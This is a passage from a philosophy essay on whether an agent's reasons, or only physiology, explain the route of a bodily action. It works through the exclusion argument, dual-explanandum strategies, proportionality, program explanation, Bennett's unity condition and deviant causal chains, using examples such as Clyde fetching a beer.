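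Scott Sturgeon, whose view Vicente discusses, doubts that the first premise applies to bodily movements. Physics may show that every quantum event has a sufficient quantum cause, but nobody claims that wanting a beer has quantum effects, only that it has effects on bodies. Sturgeon argues that our concepts of the quantum world and the everyday world are too different for us to tell whether quantum events cause everyday ones. Vicente replies that this would not help much even if it were right, because neurophysiology also offers a sufficient cause for the movement of Clyde's legs, and that cause competes with his desire more directly than a quantum cause would.

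### Two explanations of two things

One reply, called the dual explanandum strategy, is that reasons and physiology may not compete because they explain different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone whose belief causes her to hail a cab. What she believes is responsible for her hailing a cab at all, while the physical properties of her belief are responsible for which of the many ways of hailing one she uses.

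Put this way, the strategy sounds much like the strong thesis, with physiology explaining the route and the reason explaining the outcome. Other versions divide the two explanations differently.

Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, distinguishes an action from the motion that results from it. The phrase "bodily movement" can refer to either, because "move" has two uses, as in "I moved the fork" and "the fork moved". When a woman raises her arm, her action is her causing the arm to rise, and the motion is the rising that she causes. Davidson held that the two are one event. Alvarez objects that causing an event would then be the same as the event caused, which she finds absurd. Davidson saw a related difficulty, which is that the rising takes place where the arm is, but the raising seems to occupy the whole person.

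On Alvarez's view, neural events cause the motion, so they explain why the arm rose but not why the woman raised it. Dretske also distinguished behaviour from the movement it produces, but for him behaviour is an inner state's causing the movement, whereas for Alvarez the agent causes it. *Agents and their actions* (Alvarez and Hyman, 1998) argues that agents cause the results of their actions but not the actions themselves.

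This answer raises another question. If the woman causes her arm to rise, and her neurons do too, then the rising has two causes and the third premise applies to it. Alvarez could say that the two causes are not independent, because the activity of the neurons is part of what happens when a person moves her arm. That seems plausible, but it is a further claim that the distinction between action and motion does not establish.

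Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, doubts that we are explaining an event when we explain what someone did. A woman may let the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed. She does so intentionally, yet there is no event that is her letting it ring. Another woman spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. She may have put a sleeping tablet in the leading performer's drink, or just failed to turn up. Only the first involves a movement of her body, but "she wanted revenge" explains both equally well.

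Hornsby thinks the same holds when there is a movement. If someone offers a friend aspirins, we want to know why she did that, not why an event of offering aspirins took place. We are satisfied to learn that she wanted to relieve her friend's headache. Hornsby still regards this explanation as causal, but she denies that it picks out two items, a desire and a movement, and links them as cause and effect.

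Hornsby also points out that a "why" question can ask for different things depending on the stress. "Why did Mary steal the *bicycle*?" and "Why did Mary *steal* the bicycle?" call for different answers. In the same way, we can ask why the woman *drugged the performer* when staying at home would also have spoiled the show. She may well have had a reason for that, such as wanting to be there to watch. This weakens the support the example might seem to give the strong thesis, even though one reason explains the spoiled show whichever route she took.

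### Lowe on decisions and kinds of movement

Lowe, in *Substance Dualism*, comes closest to dividing explanation between reasons and physiology as the cab example does. He is an unusual dualist. He thinks a person is not the same thing as her body or brain, but has a shape, a size and other physical properties because she has a body.

Lowe's example is an audience member who raises an arm to ask a question. If we trace the bodily causes of the movement backwards, they branch out through the nervous system and never lead to a single starting point. To her, however, one decision seems to have started the movement. Lowe thinks both descriptions are correct. The neural events explain why the arm moved at a certain speed, in a certain direction and at a precise time. The decision explains why a movement of that general kind, a rising of the arm, occurred around that time.

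He supports this by asking what would have happened without each cause. Suppose someone identifies the decision with a neural event, N. N must consist of a very large number of neurons firing, so the smallest change that would remove it is a change in one or two of them. A slightly different event would then have occurred, and because nervous systems have considerable redundancy, the arm would have risen almost exactly as it did. But if the person had not made her decision, the arm would not have risen at all, so the decision is not N.

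A physicalist might reply that without this decision the person would have made an almost identical one. Lowe answers that decisions are not specific enough to have near-identical alternatives. He may decide to raise his arm "quickly and vertically", but never decides on an exact path and speed, because he does not have that much control over his limbs.

A better reply is that Lowe sets a very strict standard by counting N as gone if a single neuron fires differently. A physicalist could identify the decision with a broader pattern of activity that survives the loss of a few neurons. Without that pattern, the arm might well have stayed down, just as it would have without the decision. Lowe says his argument also rules out the weaker view that neural events "realise" decisions, but he does not work this out in detail.

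Lowe's second argument is about coincidence. He says that knowing why a particular event occurred does not necessarily mean knowing why an event of that kind occurred rather than one of another kind. From a purely physiological point of view, a particular movement may appear to be a coincidence, because it results from many independent neural events. It does not appear to be a coincidence once we consider the agent's intention, because she intended to produce a movement of that kind. Lowe therefore holds that a full explanation of human action needs both physiological and intentional causes.

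Lowe claims only that physiology may not explain why the movement was a rising of the arm rather than some other kind of movement. He does not say that the movement really is a coincidence, or that physiology fails to explain that particular movement. But his argument works only if the neural events are independent of one another. If physiologists traced them to earlier activity that coordinates the muscles, they could explain why so many separate events added up to a rising arm, and the movement would no longer look like a coincidence.

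Lowe accepts a strong version of the exclusion argument's first premise, that no chain of events leads back from a purely physical effect to a non-physical cause. But he denies that a decision is a link in such a chain. He holds that a neural event causes a particular movement, whereas a decision causes the *fact* that some movement of a certain kind occurs. In his view, nothing causes the decision itself, though the agent's reasons explain it. For example, Clyde's wanting a beer explains his decision to go to the kitchen, and that decision explains why his body made a movement of the right kind.

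One objection is that if physical causes settle everything in advance, the arm would have risen with or without the decision. Lowe grants that this may be true but calls the objection idle, because quantum physics has shown that physical causes do not settle everything in advance. But even if physical causes fix only the probability that the arm will rise, the decision may play no part in fixing it, and Lowe's argument requires the decision to make a difference.

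### Whether the movement is enough for the action

The most general objection to the strategy applies even if actions and movements are different things. Suppose that someone's body moving in a certain way is sufficient for her to have performed a certain action. Then whatever explains the movement seems to explain the action too. Vicente makes this precise with a stronger exclusion principle drawn from Kim. It rules out two independent explanations of one event, and also two independent sufficient conditions for it. If the movement is sufficient for the action, then a reason can bring about the action only by bringing about the movement, so it has to compete with physiology after all.

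The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about the cab. The content of the woman's belief makes her action a case of hailing a cab. But the physical properties of her belief produce a particular wave of the arm, and that wave already amounts to hailing a cab, so the hailing has come about twice, once through the belief's content and once through its physical properties.

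Lowe is the most exposed to this objection. If an arm rises along one exact path, it follows that an arm rises. He can reply, as with the woman's red coat, that what explains a specific fact need not explain a more general one. The neural events might then explain the arm's exact path without explaining why it rose. But they were sufficient for its rising, and Vicente's principle covers sufficient conditions as well as explanations. Lowe therefore has to show that a cause can be sufficient for a fact without explaining it. He could do this by asking which factor made the difference between the arm's rising and its staying down.

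Alvarez and Hornsby can deny that the movement is enough. An arm may rise in a spasm, and then nobody has raised it. Vicente considers a similar reply himself. A reflex and an intentional movement may be physically identical, so the physical movement alone does not make an action intentional. He thinks, however, that such a reply has to meet three conditions:

- The physical movement must not be sufficient for the intentional one, or we must at least have grounds for doubting that it is.
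- The two must differ in more than their causes.
- The competition must not start again further along, over the effects of the movement.

The second condition prevents a circular argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lilian, who reaches for a glass because she believes it contains water. Her behaviour counts as trying to get water because a belief about water caused it. If that is the only difference between her trying to get water and her arm's moving forwards, we have assumed what we set out to show, that the belief caused something. The reflex example has the same weakness. It shows that a movement without its history is not enough for an action, but a physiologist can include the history, and the movement together with the brain events that led to it might be enough.

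Alvarez has a fair answer to the second condition. She holds that causing a motion and the motion caused belong to different categories, and this does not require the motion to have special causes. Her distinction gives her two things to explain, but the motion still has the same two causes.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. When Clyde pulls open the refrigerator door, the contraction of his muscles explains why it opened, and so does his wanting a beer. Even if his action and his movement are different things, these two explanations are of the same event. Robert Matthews, whom Vicente quotes, made this objection to Hornsby's earlier work. She had held that the movements neuroscientists explain are of a different sort from the movements actions cause. Matthews argued that the two kinds of explanation would still compete somewhere unless she was willing to divide the whole natural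 world in the same way.

Vicente sketches a possible solution in which intentional movements affect only minds, by being visible to other people, while merely physical movements have all the other effects. But then Clyde's reaching for the beer, considered as something intentional, would never put the beer in his hand. Vicente concludes that this strategy is coherent but extremely demanding, and counterintuitive once spelled out. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, likewise find that none of the strategy's standard versions entirely succeeds, but they also argue that Kim can keep his principle only by giving up his long-standing criticism of non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them.

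Hornsby can resist the argument at an earlier step. Vicente's principle applies to events, and she denies that a reason explanation is about the occurrence of an event. The woman who spoiled the show by staying away, for example, made no movement that could have been sufficient for spoiling it. Vicente sets this part of her view aside because he wants to know whether the strategy works for someone who thinks that causes are real however we explain things. Hornsby's reply therefore depends on her view of explanation, and she must still account for the open door.

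Another reply does not require reasons and physiology to explain different things. Kim's principle forbids only *independent* explanations. If a reason depends on the physical states that realise it, the two might explain the same movement without any coincidence. Clyde's wanting a beer and the activity of his neurons would then compete no more than a man and his foot do when he steps on someone's toe.

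### Kim's dilemma for Dretske

Dretske's account is also a version of the strategy, since for him physiology explains the movement and reasons explain why an inner state causes that movement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports Kim's objection to it as a dilemma. If some causes of behaviour are irreducibly mental, then not every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and the first premise of the exclusion argument is false. If none are, physical causes are enough to explain the behaviour, and the problem Dretske wanted to avoid returns.

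Dretske would hardly accept the first alternative. Vicente reads him as a physicalist who takes the meaning of an inner state to be a physical property, though one that involves the state's relations to things outside the body. The fact that a state of the rat's brain indicated the light is a physical fact about the rat, the light and the cage.

The second alternative is more troublesome. While the rat was learning, each change in its brain had a local cause, also in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these local causes seem to leave the relation to the light with no causal role. Dretske can answer that the changes depended on that relation, since the rat's brain would have changed differently if the state had occurred with darkness instead. This answer works only if such dependence is enough to make something a cause. In *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach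 to Causal Explanation*, Maestrello (2013) partly defends Dretske's theory, as flawed but still valuable for explaining certain events.

### What follows for the route

Even if one of these versions met all the objections, it would not establish the strong thesis, because each allows reasons to explain some features of the route.

| Version | What physiology explains | What reasons explain | A feature of the route that reasons can explain |
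|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The bodily movement | Why an inner state causes that type of movement | Which paw the rat uses, if only one paw brings food |
| Alvarez | The motion of the body | Why the agent moved her body | Watering the garden at dusk |
| Hornsby | Why the limbs moved | Why the person did what she did | Drugging the performer |
| Lowe | The particular movement | The decision, which explains why a movement of that kind occurred | Raising the arm quickly and vertically |

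The strategy's division between what reasons explain and what physiology explains could coincide with the strong thesis's division between outcome and route, but nothing in the strategy requires this. Raising an arm slowly is as much an action as raising it. If a woman raises her arm slowly because her shoulder hurts, Alvarez can say that physiology explains the arm's slow motion and that the woman's reason explains why she raised it slowly.

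In one of Alvarez's examples, a gardener waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. This fact explains when she waters them, but not why she waters them at all, since she would have to water them anyway. Her goal of saving water matters too, because if she had wanted to waste as much as possible, the same fact would have been a reason to water at noon.

Lowe's example matters more because his version looked the most like the strong thesis. He assigns speed and direction, among other features, to the neural events. Yet he allows that a person can decide to raise her arm quickly and vertically, and that her decision then explains roughly how fast and in what direction it moved. His distinction is therefore between the approximate and exact features of the movement, and the decision can explain the approximate ones, including much of the arm's path.

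The strong thesis does not need two explananda, either. Suppose Clyde's reason is identical to an event in his brain, as the usual conclusion of the exclusion argument implies. Then the reason caused everything the brain event caused, including the step with his left foot. But as Davidson pointed out, a cause explains its effect only under some descriptions, so the reason might still explain Clyde's arrival in the kitchen and nothing about how he got there. Someone can therefore accept the strong thesis and reject the dual explanandum strategy, or the other way round.

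Lowe suggests a limit to what reasons can explain. He holds that nobody can intend to bring about what she cannot voluntarily control, so a decision never explains the exact path of an arm. The limit varies between people, since a trained dancer can decide on details of a movement that a beginner cannot. But a decision doesn't explain every detail that a person can control. Clyde led with his left foot, and he could easily have decided to, but he made no such decision, so no decision of his explains why he led with that foot.

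## How detailed an effect a goal can explain

Clyde would have stayed on the sofa if he hadn't wanted a beer, so the desire does have something to do with his setting off on his left foot. It explains why he did that rather than stay on the sofa, but not why he used his left foot rather than his right.

Philosophers call an explanation contrastive if it explains why one thing happened rather than another. Alan Garfinkel illustrated the idea in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. He gave one of his real reasons but left the priest's question unanswered.

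To answer a contrastive question, we have to cite something that favours what happened over the alternative. Given that Clyde wants a beer, his belief about the refrigerator favours going to the kitchen over staying on the sofa, but it doesn't favour leading with either foot. Perhaps his weight was on his right leg as he stood up, leaving his left free to move. That would explain why he led with the left, but it isn't one of his reasons.

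Contrasts also make the two theses easier to compare. On the strong thesis, an agent's reasons never explain why he took one route rather than another to the same outcome, whereas on the weak thesis they sometimes do.

### Causes with the right amount of detail

A contrast identifies which question to answer, but not how much detail the answer needs. The philosopher Stephen Yablo took up that problem in 1992 with an example that *Proportionality* (2021) retells. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo thinks it is better to say that the target's red colour caused her to peck than that its scarlet colour did. Mentioning scarlet suggests that the exact shade mattered, but Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target just as readily.

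A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes all the detail the effect requires and no more. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise with the notion of screening off. One factor screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. The target's being red screens off its being scarlet, because a red target of another shade would still have made the pigeon Sophie peck. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, describes another pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet, so the target's being red is too general to be proportional to her pecking, while its being scarlet is proportional.

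In these cases we keep the effect fixed and describe the cause in more or less detail. With Clyde, we keep the cause, his desire, fixed and describe the effect, his walk, in more and more detail. His desire and belief are enough for him to go to the kitchen, but not for him to go left foot first. To explain that, we have to add something, such as where his weight was.

Sometimes we have to add more detail about the agent's state of mind. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* discusses James Woodward's example of a platform that collapses under any weight over 1,000 kilograms. If a weight of 1,600 kilograms brings it down, the exact figure makes no difference to whether the platform collapses, though it may well affect how quickly. Clyde's thirst could work the same way. Any thirst above a certain strength gets him off the sofa, but if he walks faster the thirstier he is, the strength of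 his desire explains why he walked briskly rather than dawdling. His goal is a beer in either case, so a desire can explain something about how he gets it that the object of the desire alone does not.

Timothy Williamson, whose example Yablo borrows, imagines someone who keeps digging in a mine because he knows it contains gold. Suppose he had only believed this, because of a false report that the gold was in one spot. He might have found nothing there, dropped the belief and gone home, even if there was gold elsewhere in the mine. The belief would have been enough to start him digging, but knowledge better explains why he kept going. How long someone persists is part of how he acts, so the digger's knowledge helps explain how he acts.

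Other features of a route seem unrelated to the goal. In a case of Michael McDermott's, which appears in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left, and a bomb explodes. The bite explains why he used his left hand but not why the bomb exploded, because it would have gone off whichever hand he used. The bite presumably explains his choice of hand by giving him a reason for it, since his right hand hurt and he thought the left would work better. This makes the case less clear support for the strong thesis than it seems to be when we note only that the man's goal explains the explosion and the bite explains the hand.

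To defend mental causes, Yablo compared a mental state and the brain state that realises it to red and scarlet. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, red is a determinable and scarlet is one of its determinates. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the comparison fails, partly because determinates of one determinable must exclude each other, as scarlet and crimson do, and the physical states that realise a mental state do not meet this requirement. The comparison works better for effects. For example, leading with the left foot and leading with the right are both ways of setting off for the kitchen, and they exclude each other.

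### The difference-making test

List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, offer a test that gives similar results. For them, a cause C makes the difference to an effect E if two conditionals are true:

- **Positive:** if C were to occur, E would occur.
- **Negative:** if C were not to occur, E would not occur.

Their example is a flask that breaks because the water in it is boiling. The exact motion of the water molecules was sufficient to break the glass. But if the molecules had moved slightly differently, the water would still have boiled and the flask would still have broken, so their exact motion fails the negative conditional. The boiling satisfies both conditionals, since without it the flask would have stayed whole.

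Clyde's desire is like the boiling, and the exact neural state that realises it is like the motion of the molecules. We can apply the test to both, for each of two effects.

| Candidate cause | Clyde reaches the kitchen | Clyde leads with his left foot |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting a beer | Makes the difference: with the desire he goes, and without it he stays | Doesn't make the difference: with the desire, he might lead with either foot |
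| One exact neural state that realises the desire | Doesn't make the difference: without it, a similar state would realise the desire and he would still go | Doesn't make the difference: without it, he might still lead with his left foot |

His desire does not explain why he started with his left foot, and neither does his exact neural state, since many slightly different states would have led to the same start. A less specific fact probably explains it, such as which leg bore his weight, or a broad pattern of activity in the parts of his brain that control walking. A physiologist explaining why he started with that foot would therefore also have to leave out a great deal of detail.

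The verdicts depend on which other situations could easily have come about. List and Menzies picture these as possible worlds at different distances from the actual one. The table assumes that:

- Clyde's beliefs stay the same and nothing blocks his way.
- Without the desire for a beer, he would have had no other reason to go to the kitchen.
- Without that exact neural state, he would still have wanted a beer.
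- He could easily have been standing differently, and so have led with his right foot.

If Clyde would have gone to the kitchen for lemonade without the desire for a beer, then wanting a beer fails the negative conditional, and wanting a drink made the difference. If removing the neural state would also have removed the desire, then the neural state does make a difference to his reaching the kitchen. List and Menzies accept that which state makes the difference is an empirical question. In an earlier paper, *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2008), they worked out the conditions under which a version of the principle behind the exclusion argument holds.

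The assumption about posture matters most for the route. Suppose we hold Clyde's posture fixed, with his weight on his right leg. If he wants a beer, he leads with his left foot. If he doesn't want one, he stays where he is, so he doesn't lead with his left foot. Wanting a beer passes both halves of the test, so it seems to make the difference to whether he leads with his left foot.

We can avoid this result by going back to contrasts. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* proposes that contrastive causation answers the exclusion argument better than Yablo's comparison with colours does. If Clyde had not wanted a beer, he would have stayed on the sofa, not set off on his right foot. So the desire explains why he set off on his left foot rather than staying put, but not why he set off on his left foot rather than his right, even if we hold his posture fixed.

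How we read "if" also affects the verdict. On David Lewis's 1973 account, no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself, so the positive conditional is true whenever the cause and the effect both occurred. Clyde wanted a beer and led with his left foot, so it would be true that if he wanted a beer, he would lead with his left foot. List and Menzies avoid this by letting other situations count as equally close. As McDonnell explains, this is also why they deny that Alice pecked because the target was red, whereas on Lewis's account both its being red and its being scarlet caused her to peck. But the choice needs some support from outside the formal test, since we already thought that Clyde's desire didn't explain which foot he led with before we decided how to read "if".

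McDonnell's main objection is that the test makes many ordinary causal claims false. We say that a dog's bark woke the baby, although any loud noise would have woken the baby, and that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, although another poison would have killed him too. List and Menzies could answer that no other noise or poison was likely. But they assume that a crimson target could easily have replaced Sophie's scarlet one, and nothing in her story supports that assumption either.

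The test also fails when something else would have produced the effect anyway. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown it if she hadn't. Her throw plainly broke the window, yet it fails the negative conditional because the window would have broken without it. Clyde's lemonade raises the same problem. If he went to the kitchen for a beer, it would be odd to deny that wanting one led him there just because he would otherwise have gone for something else.

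*Part I* also describes a less strict version of the test, which uses probabilities. A cause is too general to the extent that the effect is improbable given the cause, and too specific to the extent that the effect is probable without it. But probabilities alone do not distinguish Clyde's reasons from his habits. If he leads with each foot half the time, wanting a beer makes a left-footed start only 50% likely. If he leads with his left foot nine times out of ten, wanting a beer makes a left-footed start very likely, although he has no more reason to use that foot.

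### Whether proportionality reflects our interests

Perhaps we prefer proportional causes only because they are more useful to know. Sophie's target was scarlet, and light of that shade reached her eye before she pecked, so someone might argue that the scarlet colour caused her to peck and that "red" is just the more helpful description.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this to accept. List and Menzies tie proportionality to the truth of causal claims, while Woodward and Brad Weslake tie it to how well a cause explains its effect, so that a disproportionate cause may be a real cause but a poor explanation. According to *Part I*, Thomas Bontly suggests that the preference for proportionate causes comes from a rule of conversation to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Anyone who mentions scarlet then implies that the shade mattered. In 1992 Yablo declined to make proportionality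 a necessary condition of causation, but in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* he states it as one.

A problem about very general causes makes the objection more pressing. Laura Franklin-Hall pointed out that a red target would make Sophie peck, but so would food, a tickle on the chin or an electric current in her cerebellum. If generality is a virtue, the best explanation of the peck should be that Sophie encountered a red target, food, a tickle or a current. Nobody prefers that explanation, or the similar one that Clyde went to the kitchen because he wanted a beer or a sandwich or had heard the smoke alarm.

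*Part II* reviews several ways to exclude them. One can require that causes correspond to natural properties, or that the different ways a cause could occur resemble one another. Woodward appeals to the principles by which scientists choose their variables, which would keep tickling and coloured targets separate. Critics find the notion of a natural property mysterious. Similarity is a matter of degree, and people who want different things from an explanation may disagree about how much is enough.

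Our interests therefore affect which question we ask, but they don't let us choose the answer. They lead us to ask about Clyde's left foot and compare it with his right, but it is a fact about Clyde that his desire favours neither, however interested we are in feet. We can still say that his desire caused the step. Davidson distinguishes causing an event from explaining it under a description, so we can apply proportionality to the explanation alone. McDonnell also prefers to treat proportionality as a virtue of explanations, though it then can't be used to answer the exclusion argument, which is about causes.

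### Program explanation

*Program Explanation* (1990), by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, develops a related view. It distinguishes between producing an effect and being relevant to it. In one example, a conductor is annoyed because someone coughs. The cough that produces the annoyance may be Fred's, but the more general fact that someone coughed explains it, since the conductor would have been just as annoyed if anyone else had coughed. Jackson and Pettit say that such a general fact "programs for" the effect, much as a computer program can ensure a result without being one of the electrical events that produce it.

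Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, gives a more exact account. A property programs for an effect if its actual realiser brings the effect about in some form, and any other possible realiser would have done so too. To make a difference, a property must program for the effect, and its absence must program for the effect's absence. Clyde's desire for a beer programs for his reaching the kitchen, because he would get there whichever neural state realised the desire. It doesn't program for his leading with his left foot, because with some realisers he would have led with his right.

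The programming account gives a better result when there is a backup. If Clyde would have gone for lemonade had he not wanted a beer, wanting a beer does not make the difference to whether he goes, but it still programs for his going. This agrees with what we would ordinarily say about him.

The main objection is that a property can program for an effect without influencing it. *Playing Pong with the Mind?* makes this objection using the computer game Pong, in which a ball on the screen appears to bounce off a bat. Meeting the bat seems to ensure that the ball rebounds, however the computer produces the picture. But the computer draws both the meeting and the rebound, and the image of the ball never pushes against the image of the bat. If the program model counts the meeting as a cause of the rebound, it may also count Clyde's desire as a cause when the desire does nothing.

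Jackson and Pettit can reply that they claimed only that the desire is relevant, not that it produces anything. This reply is consistent, but it offers less than Dretske wanted when he asked how a reason could affect behaviour. Relevance may still be enough for an account of how much a reason explains. If we want to know why Clyde ended up in the kitchen, it helps to learn that he would have ended up there whichever of many neural states had realised his desire.

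### What Dennett's Martians miss

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without supposing that anyone wants or believes anything. When a stockbroker decides to order some shares, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks.

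Dennett argues that the Martians would still miss a real pattern in human behaviour. The broker could have dialled with another finger or worded the order differently, or a different broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians would know the broker's route down to the last particle without knowing what it has in common with the other routes that would have led to the same purchase.

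Yablo quotes a similar point from the philosopher W. V. Quine, about a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many physiological states would count as the cat's wanting to get onto the roof. Quine thought that no manageable anatomical description could pick out exactly those states, even if we knew everything about cats. Their common feature is their relation to the cat's being on the roof.

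One might object that the Martians haven't missed any fact. If they can calculate what any arrangement of particles will do, they can also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger. They lack only a short way to state the results. Dennett could answer that the Martians would first have to know which arrangements to compare. Someone who groups a phone call, a letter and a nod across the trading floor as ways of ordering the same shares already sees the pattern, because nothing about the particles suggests that grouping.

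Even a real pattern need not explain the behaviour that fits it. Dennett is willing to describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm and believing that it is too cold, and someone could predict from this description when the heater will come on. That leaves open whether the description explains anything that the bending of a metal strip does not.

### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a goal does not explain a thermostat's behaviour. We can say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. The second description covers the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett thinks we should reject a goal explanation as false when one mechanism accounts for everything it covers.

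On this view, a goal explanation is justified only if it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism covers. Bennett calls this requirement the unity condition and treats it as a matter of degree. An animal that seeks food may run, dig, swim, leap or keep still, and it may respond to sights, smells or sounds. These episodes are alike in that the animal has evidence that a certain movement will get it food, and makes that movement. We could explain why a chameleon flicks its tongue at a fly by saying that it wants the fly and believes that this is how to get it. Most of us would think less of that explanation if we learned that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue controlled the whole performance.

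The condition allows goal explanations and physiological ones to be compatible. Bennett allows that each episode, taken separately, has a deeper and more general chemical explanation. The goal explanation shows what the episodes share and lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow." This prediction specifies an outcome and nothing about the route, as the strong thesis would lead us to expect.

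But Bennett's formula also mentions a *kind of movement*, the kind that the animal's evidence indicates will achieve its goal. If the rabbit has gone down a hole and the animal has evidence that digging will reach it, the formula lets us predict that the animal will dig rather than leap. Its goal and evidence together explain why it digs, but not which paw it uses, unless its evidence favours one paw.

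Bennett's unity condition is stricter than Dretske's account in one respect. A rat that always presses a lever with the same paw when a light comes on has one kind of input and one kind of output. Dretske's account allows that learning can give the rat a simple belief that the light is on. For Bennett, this behaviour alone gives us no reason to speak of beliefs or goals, though it may belong with other things the rat does to get food.

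Christopher Peacocke rejected the condition because it implies that a creature with only one way of catching flies cannot be pursuing a goal. Bennett replies that if one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, there is little reason to credit the creature with a goal. But if the creature makes the same movement in response to many kinds of clue, it meets the condition, because no single mechanism connects all the clues with the movement.

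A harder case for Bennett would be an old wolf that has lost every way of hunting except one. It seems to want food as much as ever. But its present behaviour might no longer meet Bennett's condition, and it would be strange if losing its other abilities changed why it makes a particular leap. Bennett could count the wolf's past behaviour, or what it would do in other circumstances, as part of the pattern.

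Bennett himself raises a further problem. Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they happen to be exactly the cities he knows of whose governments have a ward system. That pattern doesn't explain why he hates Detroit, or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. An animal's many ways of getting food might be a coincidence of the same kind. Bennett's answer is that evolution may have preserved them *because* they get food, or that the animal can learn new ways and drop those that stop working. Either would give us reason to expect the animal to get food in ways we have not yet seen. If he is right, explaining behaviour by a goal requires a history of this kind or an ability to learn, as well as a pattern.

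### Picking one of two identical things

A shopper who wants a can of tomato soup takes one from a row of identical cans. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used this case in "Picking and Choosing" (1977) to distinguish choosing, which people do for reasons, from picking, which they do when they are indifferent between the alternatives. They argued that picking is very common.

Someone who would rather have either of two cans than neither, but doesn't prefer one to the other, has a reason to take a can but no reason to take a particular one. Her reason therefore explains why she took a can, but not why she took the one she did. Buridan's ass, which in the traditional story starves between two equally good bales of hay, has just as good a reason to start eating, but mistakenly waits for a reason to prefer one bale.

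Something still causes the shopper's hand to go to one can. People tend to take what is easy to see, and manufacturers pay for conspicuous places on the shelf. A can's position may therefore explain why she took it rather than the one beside it, even if its position wasn't her reason. But if she took the nearest can to avoid stretching, she had a reason and did choose that can over the others.

*Desiring Thisness* (2008) discusses an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggests that the shopper might simply feel like taking one can rather than the other, even though they do not differ in any way that matters to her. If so, her desire is for that particular can and explains why she took it, but she can give no further reason for wanting that one. Similarly, Clyde might suddenly feel like setting off on his left foot. That desire would explain the step, although his desire for a beer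 still would not.

Clyde normally doesn't even pick a foot, because he gives no thought to his feet, whereas someone who picks a can sees several and settles on one. If he knew that he could go either way and took the hall for no particular reason, then he picked the hall, much as the shopper picks a can. He could not have picked which muscle fibres would contract, because he had no way of selecting them. His reasons explain none of these three features, even if he picked the hall.

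### When the movement is the goal

So far the agent's goal has been to have something or to be somewhere, and its movements have been a means to that goal. A dancer may want only to raise her left arm slowly in a wide curve. If she had wanted to raise her right arm, she would have raised that one. Her goal explains why she raised her left arm rather than her right, and why she raised it slowly rather than fast.

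This differs from caring about one's movements for the sake of something else. Clyde may tiptoe to the kitchen to avoid waking the baby, but he would stop tiptoeing if the baby weren't home. The dancer, by contrast, would not be satisfied if a machine lifted her arm along the same curve. Sports and games often have goals like the dancer's. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so dropping it in by hand would defeat her purpose. Someone who wants to *walk* to the top of a mountain doesn't get what he wants by taking the cable car, though it leaves him in the same place.

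These cases make it harder to distinguish outcome from route. An outcome is supposed to leave out how the agent produced it, but the walker's goal includes how he gets to the summit. A defender of the strong thesis could say that the walker's outcome is having walked there. But then his reason explains why he went on foot, which we would have counted as part of the route if he had only wanted to see the view. So the same movement would count as outcome or route depending on what the agent wants.

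Even the dancer's goal leaves some details of her movement open. She may want a slow, wide curve without wanting it to last exactly 4.1 seconds. With practice she can aim at finer details, such as a pause of the wrist just before her arm reaches its full height, and her goal then explains the pause too. If the strong thesis counts everything she aims at as outcome, it allows her reasons to explain nearly everything her audience came to see.

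## How intentions guide movement

A person's desire can cause his body to do exactly what he wants without his doing it on purpose. In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. Having a reason to let go made the climber let go, but he did not let go for that reason. As Brewer puts it, the fact that his belief and desire gave him a reason to let go played no causal part.

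Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci describes the climber's case as basic deviance, because the chain goes wrong between the mind and the movement. In consequential deviance, it goes wrong after the movement. For instance, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

The case of the nervous climber is a problem for the strong thesis. A second climber with the same desire and belief might calmly open his hand, with the same outcome. His reason would explain why the man fell, but the nervous climber's reason does not explain the fall in the same way. The two cases differ only in how the desire and belief led to the loosened grip, so an account of reasons can't ignore how reasons produce movement.

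But this doesn't refute the strong thesis by itself. It shows that the truth of a reason explanation depends on how the movement came about, but not whether the reason explains any feature of the movement. Similarly, a photograph shows the queen only if light from her passed through the lens in the right way, but it does not show the lens. To draw a conclusion about routes from the climber example, one has to say what the right way for the movement to come about is.

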